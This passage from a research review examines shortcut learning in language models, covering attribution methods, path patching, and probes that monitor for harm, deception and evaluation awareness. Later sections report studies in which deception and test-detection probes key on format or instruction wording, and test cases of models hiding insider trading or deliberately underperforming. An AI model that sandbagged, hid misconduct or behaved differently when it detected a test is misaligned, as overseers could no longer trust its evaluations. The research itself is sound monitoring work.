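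Methods that score how much each word affects a model's output can disagree, and *GRANITE* (2026) identifies two sources of disagreement. The first is joint effects between words. Suppose a model adds 3 points to its score for "not urgent" only when a message contains both "please" and "thanks". Deleting either word removes all 3 points, so a method based on deletion gives each word a score of 3. Adding either word to a message with neither changes nothing, which suggests a score of 0. Shapley values, which average over every order in which the words could be added, give each word 1.5. The second source is what a method substitutes for a feature it removes. If polite messages also tend to be long, one method might remove "please" alone, while another might compare the message with typical messages that lack "please", which would also be shorter.

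Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method relies on such assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1).

To test which methods detect shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues added made-up tokens to some of the training texts so that these tokens determined the label. They confirmed that BERT had learned to follow the tokens, then checked how often each method ranked them highest. Ranking tokens by the overall size of the gradient put the planted ones first at least 87% of the time in all nine tests, and at least 99% of the time in seven. Averaging the numbers in the same gradient, which lets positive and negative ones cancel out, succeeded only 34% to 46% of the time. For integrated gradients, the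 success rate on one set of film reviews ranged from 28% to 99% depending on which blank input was used for comparison. The best method for BERT also did much worse on an older type of network, so a method that works on one model may fail on another.

Attribution scores can show a pattern even when the training data contains none. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained models on random strings of 20 tokens with random labels. On strings of periods and commas, the gradient method scored the first token much higher than the others. Integrated gradients scored the positions more evenly but gave periods higher scores than commas. Some of these differences may reflect how the models behave, since a model trained on noise might happen to react to the first token. But the methods gave different results for the same models, so at least some of them must add bias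 of their own.

Attention weights are part of the model's computation, but they can mislead too. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to classify film reviews. It could attend only to the first five words of a review and to the letters A, B, C and D, which were added to every review. The network put 68% of its attention on "A" for positive reviews and 93% on the other three letters for negative ones. It had learned to use the letters as a code for the label, so a map of its attention would highlight the letters rather than the words that determined which letters it attended to.

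### Path patching

A stronger method is to change the model's activations and see how the output changes. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this to trace a shortcut they had planted in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They trained it to classify two-sentence extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. In the training data, one "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and one "bad" actor only in negative ones. The names occurred in 0.3% of the reviews, or about 72. The table shows the average accuracy of four models, each trained with a different pair of names.

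| Name in the test review | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original actor | 84.1% | 69.9% |
| "Good" actor | 96.8% | 33.4% |
| "Bad" actor | 54.3% | 87.4% |

When the actor's name was associated with the opposite sentiment from the review, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points. The size of the drop depended on the names. The four models' accuracy on negative reviews with the "good" actor ranged from 16% to 56%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the models got nearly all of these negative reviews wrong.

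**Path patching** can show how a name like this reaches the output:

1. **Run the original text.** This might be a positive review that mentions the "bad" actor. Record the gap between the model's scores for the two labels.
2. **Run a version with the cue replaced.** Use a neutral name with the same number of tokens, and save the model's activations.
3. **Run the original again with one substitution.** Copy the saved output of a single component, such as an attention head, into this run. Allow the change to reach only chosen later parts of the model, which separates the component's direct effect on the output from its effect through other components.
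4. **Measure the change in the gap.** If the original favored "negative" by 2 points and the patched run favors it by 0.5, the component carried much of the name's influence.

The researchers repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component to find the ones that affect the output directly. They then trace the route backward by patching earlier components only along paths that pass through these components.

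Eshuijs and colleagues traced a shortcut based on a planted name, using 200 positive reviews. A few attention heads in the late layers had the largest direct effect on the label. The most important head gave more attention to the planted name than to neutral names, and its output had a stronger effect on the label when the planted name was present. These heads depended mainly on a component in the first layer that processes each token position separately. The researchers propose that early components attach an association to the name, and the late heads carry it to the position where the model forms its answer.

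To test this route, the researchers copied its activations from reviews with the "bad" actor's name into runs with a neutral name. On positive reviews, the "bad" actor's name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the copied activations alone lowered it by 11.0, about 57% of the effect. On negative reviews, the name raised accuracy, and the copied activations reproduced 69% of that gain. The route therefore accounts for more than half of the shortcut, but some of the name's influence reaches the output in other ways.

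Eshuijs and colleagues say the model makes a decision before it has processed the whole review. This is true at the position of the name, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and the activations there can't include information from later words. But the late heads add their information at the end of the text, where the entire review is available. The model may therefore process the whole review and still give the name too much weight, like the model in the "please" example, which weighs its evidence perfectly.

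### Scoring and disabling the heads

Eshuijs and colleagues turned their findings into an attribution method called Head-based Token Attribution. It selects the heads that most favor one label over the other, then gives each token *i* the score

Σ *A*ᵢ × *D*ᵢ,

summed over those heads. *A*ᵢ is the attention that a head gives the token from the position of the answer, and *D*ᵢ is how strongly the information it would copy from the token favors one label. If a head gives a name 60% of its attention and the information there favors "negative" by 2 points, that head adds 1.2 to the name's score in the direction of "negative".

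The method distinguished planted names from neutral ones about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. It needs only one run of the model, while LIME needs a thousand or more. In a review that ended "Rating: 4/10", it gave the highest score to "10", a known shortcut in these reviews, while LIME's top word was "vampire". However, the score identifies the token where an attention head reads the information, which may not be the token it came from. For example, by the late layers, the period at the end of a sentence can hold information about the whole sentence.

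In the model tested, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, and disabling the selected heads reduced that loss to 6. Accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point, so the heads contributed little to ordinary classification. With the heads disabled, the "bad" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than a point, but the "good" actor's name still lowered it by 11 points on negative ones.

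Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, explain why experiments that disable attention heads can mislead. Other heads may compensate for a disabled one, making it look less important than it was. Setting a head's output to zero can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, and a single head may have several functions.

A planted name is also easier to trace than most natural cues. It occupies a few tokens, and researchers can swap it for another name of the same length. Politeness can involve words throughout a message, and a less polite version rarely matches the original token for token. Weaker cues may also be harder to trace. When Eshuijs and colleagues put the names in fewer training reviews, more components contributed to the shortcut, and the most important attention head no longer treated planted and neutral names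 differently. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards, so a modern chatbot may not process even a simple cue the same way.

### Separating mixed features

A single number in a model's activations usually contributes to many features, so changing it can affect more than the cue. A **sparse autoencoder** is a small network that tries to separate these features. It converts the activations **h** at one position into a much longer list **z**, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

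**z** = ReLU(*W*ₑ**h** + **b**ₑ), **ĥ** = *W*_d**z** + **b**_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants **b** to minimize

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁.

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes large or numerous entries in **z**. Ideally, each entry stands for one recognizable feature, such as bold text. Researchers can set that entry to zero, rebuild the activations and continue running the model. They can also look for routes between features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) did this in the small version of GPT-2 and reported routes that reflect spurious correlations, but only as a qualitative case study.

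In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to reduce reward models' preference for formatted replies. They generated 500 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair had the same words, but only one had Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. They then looked for features that were consistently more active in the formatted versions and set the top ten to zero.

The test used the three kinds of reply pairs in RM-Bench. In Easy pairs, the better reply also has better formatting. In Normal pairs, both replies have the same formatting, and in Hard pairs, the worse reply has better formatting. The table gives average accuracy over six reward models. The last row is for a simpler method, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain replies from the activations.

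| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

SteerRM raised accuracy on the Hard pairs by 7.3 points and lowered it on the Easy pairs by 5.1, as expected if the models had been using formatting as a shortcut. Accuracy on the Normal pairs changed little, which suggests that the models could still judge content. But the gap between Easy and Hard shrank only from about 42 points to 30. Most of the models' preference for style therefore remained, although Sun and colleagues say their method eliminates differences based on format. Some of the remaining preference may concern aspects of style other than Markdown.

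Subtracting the average difference reduced accuracy on the Normal pairs almost to chance. Sun and colleagues conclude that formatting and quality are too mixed in the activations to separate without a sparse autoencoder. However, they subtracted the full difference at each chosen layer, and a smaller adjustment might have lowered accuracy less.

Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. This fits the idea that early layers handle the surface of a text, but the researchers searched only the first ten layers because their autoencoders could not rebuild later activations accurately. The features also play different roles in different models. When the researchers took the features they had found in one reward model and disabled them in another, Tulu, Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the Hard pairs but fell from 73.8% to 63.4% on the Normal pairs.

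A smaller test added polite phrases to the worse replies. This lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%. The reported results don't include SteerRM's accuracy without the polite phrases, so some of the gain may be unrelated to politeness.

### Detecting changes that reverse a preference

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study replies whose ranking had changed after an edit. In some pairs, GPT-4o paraphrased both replies until the reward model preferred the worse one. In others, the researchers added a warning to the better reply and a phrase such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one. They then trained a classifier on activations from the reward model's twelfth layer to tell the edited pairs from the originals.

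On a set of replies about harmful requests, the classifier was right about 51% to 56% of paraphrased pairs when it used the raw activations and 92% to 95% when it used the autoencoder's features. The raw activations also contained the information needed to classify the pairs, because the autoencoder computes its features from them. But the researchers averaged over all the tokens in a reply before classifying it, which may have blurred the features together in the raw activations. The autoencoder had already separated them at each token.

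GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases, so the classifier may also have detected its writing style instead of whatever reversed the reward model's preference. A better test would compare paraphrases that reversed the preference with ones that didn't.

The researchers also trained a correction that adjusts the reward model's score using the autoencoder's features. They kept only pairs where the edit had reversed the preference, so the uncorrected model got none of them right. For added phrases, the correction restored the right preference in 81% to 100% of pairs, depending on the reward model and dataset. For paraphrases, it restored 21% to 65% on the harmful requests and 52% to 82% on factual questions. A fixed phrase seems much easier to correct for than a general change of wording, which natural differences in tone resemble more closely.

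### When a model stores a cue but may not use it

Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as politeness from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. A model that classified urgency by content alone would still encode "please" in its early activations, because the word is part of the input.

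Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a way to tell when a stored cue is harmful. The method trains one probe to read the right label and another to read the cue, then compares their weights, **w**_c and **w**_s:

CDRE = |**w**_c · **w**_s| / (‖**w**_c‖ ‖**w**_s‖).

Correlation-dependent representational entanglement (CDRE) is 1 if the two probes read the same direction in the activations and 0 if their directions are at right angles. Singh argues that a cue does more harm when the directions are closer.

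Singh trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data with one of three cues. For film reviews, Singh used either capital letters to mark negative reviews or the labels "Speaker 1:" for positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" for negative ones. The third cue was word overlap between pairs of sentences. When 99% of the training reviews had the capitalization cue, Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% without the cue. CDRE was high for this cue and lower for the speaker labels, even though a probe could detect the labels almost perfectly.

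Penalizing CDRE during training improved accuracy without the cue when that cue was capitalization or word overlap, but not when it was speaker labels. These results need replication because all four improvements were exactly 10.0 points and both models lost exactly 0.2 points with speaker labels, which would be surprising in separate training runs. The figures showing additional runs also label them "illustrative".

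A model can rely on a cue even when the cue's CDRE is low. In the penalty experiments, Llama's CDRE for speaker labels was only 0.007 before the penalty was applied, yet its accuracy was 14.0 points lower without the labels than with them, almost the same as the 15.0-point gap for word overlap. The model was clearly using the speaker labels, although the two probes' directions were almost unrelated. A more direct test of whether a model uses a cue is to change the activations that carry it and measure the effect on the output, as in path patching.

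## Do probes that classify conversations detect format instead of intent?

Probes take little compute to run, so developers use them to monitor conversations for harmful requests and deception. Researchers also use them to study whether a model can distinguish tests from real conversations. A probe is a classifier with its own training data, so it can learn a shortcut even if the language model does not.

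### How a probe learns a shortcut of its own

A **linear probe** turns the activations at one layer into a score:

*s* = **w** · **x** + *b*,

where **x** is the list of activations, **w** holds one weight for each of them, and *b* is a constant. The estimated probability of a label such as "harmful" is 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), so a positive score means "more likely than not". To train the probe, researchers run labeled conversations through the language model and save the activations. They then adjust **w** and *b* to minimize the average of −ln P for the correct labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model itself doesn't change.

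The activations also contain information about topic, length and layout, and the probe can use any of it that predicts the label. Suppose three of a model's activations are 1 for an exam-style question and −1 for a casual message, while a fourth is 1 for a test and −1 for a real request. If every test in the training data is exam-style and every real request is casual, all four activations predict the label perfectly, and training gives them equal weights. With weights of 1, the training examples score 4 and −4. But a real request in exam format scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the probe classifies it as a test, and a casually worded test scores −2, so the probe classifies it as a real request. The probe makes these errors even though the fourth activation encodes the purpose, which the language model might have relied on.

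Adding casually written tests and real requests in exam format to the training data solves the problem in this example. Format no longer predicts the label, so the three format weights fall to zero.

Real probes have failed in similar ways. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early probes for distinguishing true from false statements failed on simple negations, perhaps because they had learned features that correlated with truth in their training data, rather than truth itself.

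### Separating a test's purpose from its format

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better during tests than in use, the test results will be misleading. Earlier studies often trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from casual chats, so the two groups differed in format as well as purpose.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with four groups of prompts:

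- **Tests in exam format:** questions from standard benchmarks, such as multiple-choice questions.
- **Casual tests:** the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.
- **Casual real requests:** the first messages of chats that users had shared.
- **Real requests in exam format:** the same kind of messages, rewritten by a language model as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

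The standard probe read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was trained on only the first and third groups, which Devbunova matched in length. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests, along with the percentages for a perfect format detector and a perfect purpose detector.

| | Test, exam format | Test, casual | Real, casual | Real, exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
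| Perfect format detector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Perfect purpose detector | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard probe | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Probe trained on all four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe was right 99% of the time on the two groups it trained on. Its accuracy averaged 51% across all four groups, weighted equally, which is almost the same as the 50% a format detector would score. The probe classified almost none of the real requests as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the exam layout, so formal language alone didn't cause the errors.

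The experiment is weaker evidence about the language model than about the probe. A person who saw a user's request rewritten with four answer options might also take it for a test. If the model recognizes tests by their format, a probe that responds to format could be correctly detecting that recognition. Devbunova claims only that the standard probe can't isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

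Some evidence suggests that small models rely on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In models with about 12 billion, this share was about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved the context or a benchmark the model recognized. However, a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

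### What remains after controlling for format

The probe trained on all four groups was right about 98% of the time, which suggests that the activations contain something besides format. But Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same sources as its training data. All the real requests came from one collection of chats and none of the tests did, so the probe could have learned to recognize the sources. The casual tests were also shorter than the other prompts.

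Devbunova gave the probe 920 prompts from two safety-testing collections, and it classified every one as a real request. These prompts may contain no sign of a test, since a harmful request can read the same in a test as in real use. Even so, the result does not support the idea that the probe recognizes tests in general.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's prompts to examine many more models. They measured performance with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real request. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does a perfect format detector if the four groups are equally large. When they asked the models directly whether each prompt was a test, the best model scored 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts.

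Probes trained on a separate set of prompts did better. For ten Gemma models, the probe at the best layer scored between 0.63 and 0.75, which is evidence of a modest signal beyond format. The average over all layers was 0.46 to 0.60, so some of the best layers' advantage may come from picking the highest of many scores.

Nayan and colleagues also trained a probe on questions about whether a text came from testing or real use, then altered the questions. Gemma2-9B-Instruct's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.98. They conclude that the internal signal doesn't depend on surface form. But the alterations only added the same passage before or after every question, so the original question was still there, along with any cue the probe might have learned from it.

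In another experiment, the researchers found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that separated tests from real use. Adding it at three layers changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. The model therefore seems to use this direction, but the direction could represent how a test looks as well as its purpose.

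Besides format, the model that wrote a conversation can be a confounding feature. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked six models whether transcripts of real use came from a test. The identity of the writing model explained 11.25% of the variance in their answers, and all six found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most realistic. A probe could learn the same cue if different models wrote its test conversations and its real ones.

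Some newer probes use more closely matched examples. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that share the same task, style and length and differ only in wording that suggests either a test or real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares sentences in which a model mentions being in a test with other sentences of similar length and format. This matching makes a probe less likely to rely on layout, but the probe could still learn to detect words such as "benchmark".

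### Harmful requests and alarming words

Harmful requests often contain alarming words, so a probe can score well by detecting those words alone. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reported this problem in probes that were more than 98% accurate on text like their training data. According to the summary in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), those probes relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Simple classifiers that counted words scored just as well, but both kinds failed on new datasets.

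Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to make alarming words a less reliable sign of harmful intent. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" On types of prompts left out of training, probes for four models had average AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93. The best text-only classifier scored 0.73, so the probes used more than the words.

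Tsatsos then tried the probes on prompts from other sources:

| Prompts | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|
| Toxic requests | 59–81% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 29–42% |
| Ordinary requests | 0–3% |

The probes separated the toxic requests from the harmless but alarming ones with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. They therefore seem to detect, in part, the appearance of harm. Some of the apparent false alarms could be errors in the labels, which came from the benchmark's own moderation process.

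Errors like these would matter in deployment because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1,000 requests include 10 harmful ones, 100 that only sound harmful, and 890 ordinary ones. A probe that flags 70% of the harmful requests, 35% of those that only sound harmful, and 1% of the ordinary ones would catch 7 harmful requests and flag about 44 harmless ones.

A probe can keep both its performance and its bias when it is applied to a new model. Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to two newer models trained from the one it was built on. The probes' AUROC on XSTest barely changed, but on the newer models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

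### What deception probes learn from their instructions

One common way to train a deception probe is to give a model the same factual statement after two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to use the model's activations during the statement to identify which instruction preceded it.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

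The researchers argue that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than particular content. Both classes contain the same statements, so a probe can learn the difference only from the instructions. The figures don't establish that it detects intent, because the choice of instructions could matter just as much if the probe were responding to their wording or to the role they assign.

Across ten datasets, a probe with standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at different types of deception raised the average to 0.797. That average is inflated because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results, but luck doesn't explain all of the gain. The probe they chose using half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.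 The researchers conclude that deception takes several forms that need different probes. The probes may also share surface features with some datasets and not others.

In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. They suspect that the probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

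von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a similar pattern when they separated truth from obedience. In one test, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. The exception tended to rank answers backward in other tests.

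They also had models play characters who gave false answers, such as a flat-earther, and compared those answers with a normal assistant's true ones. Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but the instructions alone could predict which answers were false. When the researchers put both true and false answers after the same character's instructions, one probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, while two others' scores stayed almost the same.

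Whether the low scores are errors depends on the purpose of the probe. When a model playing a flat-earther denies that the Earth is round, the character isn't lying, because it believes the denial. But Von Klinski and colleagues count the statement as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant. That definition suits a monitor meant to protect users from falsehoods.

Their own probe was trained on simple facts, including cases where following the instructions meant giving the wrong answer, so truth and obedience no longer went together. The probe scored 0.976 on a test where both answers followed the same character's instructions. It also scored 1.000 on the bracket test, which is less surprising because its training targeted that cue. Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe was nearly perfect on the bracket test and two similar tests, but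 scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's instructions.

### Proposals for better transfer

A probe can transfer well to a new topic and still rely on a shortcut. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies may have shared a template, and a probe that detected the template would have worked equally well on every topic.

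Changing the training data, as Devbunova and von Klinski and colleagues did, works best when researchers already know the cue. They can then also remove the cue from the activations. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends estimating the part of the activations that format can predict, subtracting it, and training a probe on the rest. But if format and label are closely linked, the subtraction can also remove real information about the label.

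Another approach limits which activation directions a probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) started with the 100 directions along which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations varied most in a set of role-playing scenarios. A language model compared the examples with the highest and lowest values on each direction, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to hold elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars then trained a probe on only the 19 directions with the best ratings.

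They tested it on a model that hid insider trading in a report and on one that deliberately underperformed. The table gives AUROC.

| Directions available to the probe | Hidden insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen using labeled examples of the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row shows that some directions transfer well, but finding them required labels from the new task. Descriptions were a good substitute for these labels in one case and a poor one in the other. Using only the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily worked no better than using all of them, which is consistent with the probe having relied on features specific to its training data.

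In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had small Llama models play deceptive characters, such as a "spin doctor", and honest ones, such as a "fact checker". They averaged the activations for each character and found the three main directions along which the characters differed. A probe that used only the activations' coordinates along these three directions transferred better than an ordinary probe between most pairs of datasets, especially where the ordinary probe did badly. It sometimes did worse on new examples from its own training dataset.

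The two studies used different models and mostly different datasets, so their results don't show which method is better. The character-based directions might track the role a model is playing instead of whether a statement is misleading. Von Klinski and colleagues' test with shared instructions could check for this.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe then read the model's activations. They tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. Average AUROC rose by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose AUROC was already near the maximum.

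Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B" without explaining what they meant worked about as well. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on telling the model to look for harm. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. Each test compared one dataset's malicious prompts with the same pool of harmless ones, so the probe could also have improved by getting better at telling the sources apart. Testing it on harmless prompts that sound harmful, as Tsatsos did, would help show how much of the improvement comes from recognizing harm.

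## Do scale, reasoning or retraining remove shortcuts?

Larger models and models that write out their reasoning do better on most tests, but more capacity or more reasoning doesn't change what the training data reward. In the "please" example, even a model that weighs its training evidence perfectly follows the cue.

### Larger models

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, all now old, on Shortcut Suite, which covers six possible shortcuts in judging whether one sentence implies another. Three are the word-overlap rules from HANS, and the others involve negation, extra phrases at different positions, and Biblical style.

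They conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their results for three sizes of Llama 2 support this only when the prompt included worked examples. The table gives average accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap points to the wrong answer.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Three examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 2 13B | 16% | 24% |
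| Llama 2 70B | 43% | 3% |

GPT-4 averaged about 85% without examples and 88% with them, far above all three. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of performance. The OLMo-2 models trained on sentence templates also support this, since all three sizes lost similar amounts of accuracy.

Some of the low scores may not reflect a shortcut. With examples in the prompt, ChatGLM3-6B got every misleading pair wrong and every other HANS pair right. It scored only 36% on ordinary pairs with three possible labels, so it may have answered "implied" to almost everything. That explanation doesn't fit Llama 2 70B, which scored 58% on the ordinary pairs.

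The negation test has a similar weakness. Adding an irrelevant true statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%. But repeating "and red is red", which contains no negation, lowered it to 67.4%, so much of the loss may come from the strangeness of the text rather than the negation.

### Missing an unstated constraint

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread on social media. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Most chatbots said to walk, although the car has to be at the car wash.

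A model that answers "drive" hasn't necessarily noticed this, because it might recommend driving whatever the errand. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", so the object is no longer too heavy to carry. The right choice in the first version is the more demanding option, such as driving, and in the second it is the easier one. The measure is

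selectivity = P(demanding option | needed) − P(demanding option | not needed).

A model that always says "drive" scores zero. The table shows four of the ten models and the people who checked the questions. (The differences come from unrounded figures.)

| | Chose the demanding option when needed | Chose it when not needed | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
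| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| People | 97% | 10% | 87 |

The best model scored as well as people, although the people's score is inflated because questions were selected based on how well people agreed on them. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint but often applied one that wasn't there. The hardest questions were still those like the car wash question, where an object has to be at the destination. On average, models chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car.

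Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for seven open models. They compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, although distance should not matter when the car itself has to be there. The need for the car only lowered the preference by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 in log-odds depending on the model.

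So the models seem to add the constraint to the other evidence, much as the perfect weigher in the "please" example adds content to the cue. Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 meters. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away, so a modest push was enough to overcome that preference. Among the other six, model size did not predict how strongly a model preferred walking.

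Distance is relevant to most decisions about walking, so it isn't a spurious signal like "please". The models err by giving it weight even when it doesn't matter. The experiment doesn't show whether this error comes from the training data.

### Inconsistent answers

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), measures how reliably models answer questions that people find easy. It has 136 families of four closely related questions. The strictest score is the estimated chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strictest score.

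Random slips could produce a drop of that size. A model that gets 1% of its answers wrong at random will get 16 in a row right about 85% of the time, and one that gets 3% wrong will do so about 61% of the time. The best models got roughly 3% wrong but did much better than 61%, so their mistakes must cluster in certain questions. A shortcut could cause such clusters, but so could pictures that are hard for a model to read. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

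A shortcut can even make a model more consistent. The cue-only model for customer messages always gives the same answer to the same message, even when it is wrong, so repeating a question reveals little about shortcuts. Varying the question could reveal more, but Kelly and colleagues' variants don't isolate one suspected cue. They change names, the order of clauses or the layout, and sometimes the right answer too. The researchers also kept only questions and variants that at least one model had failed, so the results can't show how often a harmless edit changes an answer in general.

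### When written reasoning follows the cue

Reasoning helps a model avoid shortcuts only if the steps follow from the evidence and the answer follows from the steps. A transformer's architecture guarantees neither, because the position where the model forms its answer can draw on the prompt as well as the written steps. A cue in the prompt can therefore shape the steps, or it can affect the answer directly while the steps have no effect on it.

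In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, Gemini-Pro gave an explanation that looks orderly but repeats the mistake that word overlap encourages. The premise was "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", and the hypothesis was that the professor recommended them. Gemini-Pro wrote that the second sentence restated the first and concluded that it was implied, although it was the manager who recommended the bankers.

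Yuan and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step usually reduced the damage from shortcuts. Some of that improvement is only a change in which answer a model favors. On one type of HANS pair, reasoning raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 6% to 57% when the right answer was "not implied", but lowered it from nearly 100% to 53% when the right answer was "implied". This removed the model's lean toward "implied", but overall accuracy on those pairs rose only from about 53% to 55%.

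The test of unstated constraints gives even less support to prompts that ask for reasoning. Telling four models to think step by step changed their selectivity by at most 1.3 percentage points. Across three prompts and four models, only one combination gave a reliable gain, of about four points. This is a weak test of reasoning itself, partly because at least one of the models, DeepSeek R1, already reasons before it answers. The standard format also put the answer on the first line, so if the reasoning prompts kept that format, any visible steps came too late to help.

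Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) studied how such reasoning arises in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* They trained small transformers from scratch on lines such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96,

where numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. The middle expression is the written reasoning. To find out whether a model used it, they changed its first number and looked at the answer. If "18 − 19" becomes "20 − 19", a model that follows the step should answer 1. A model that works directly from the original question should still answer 96.

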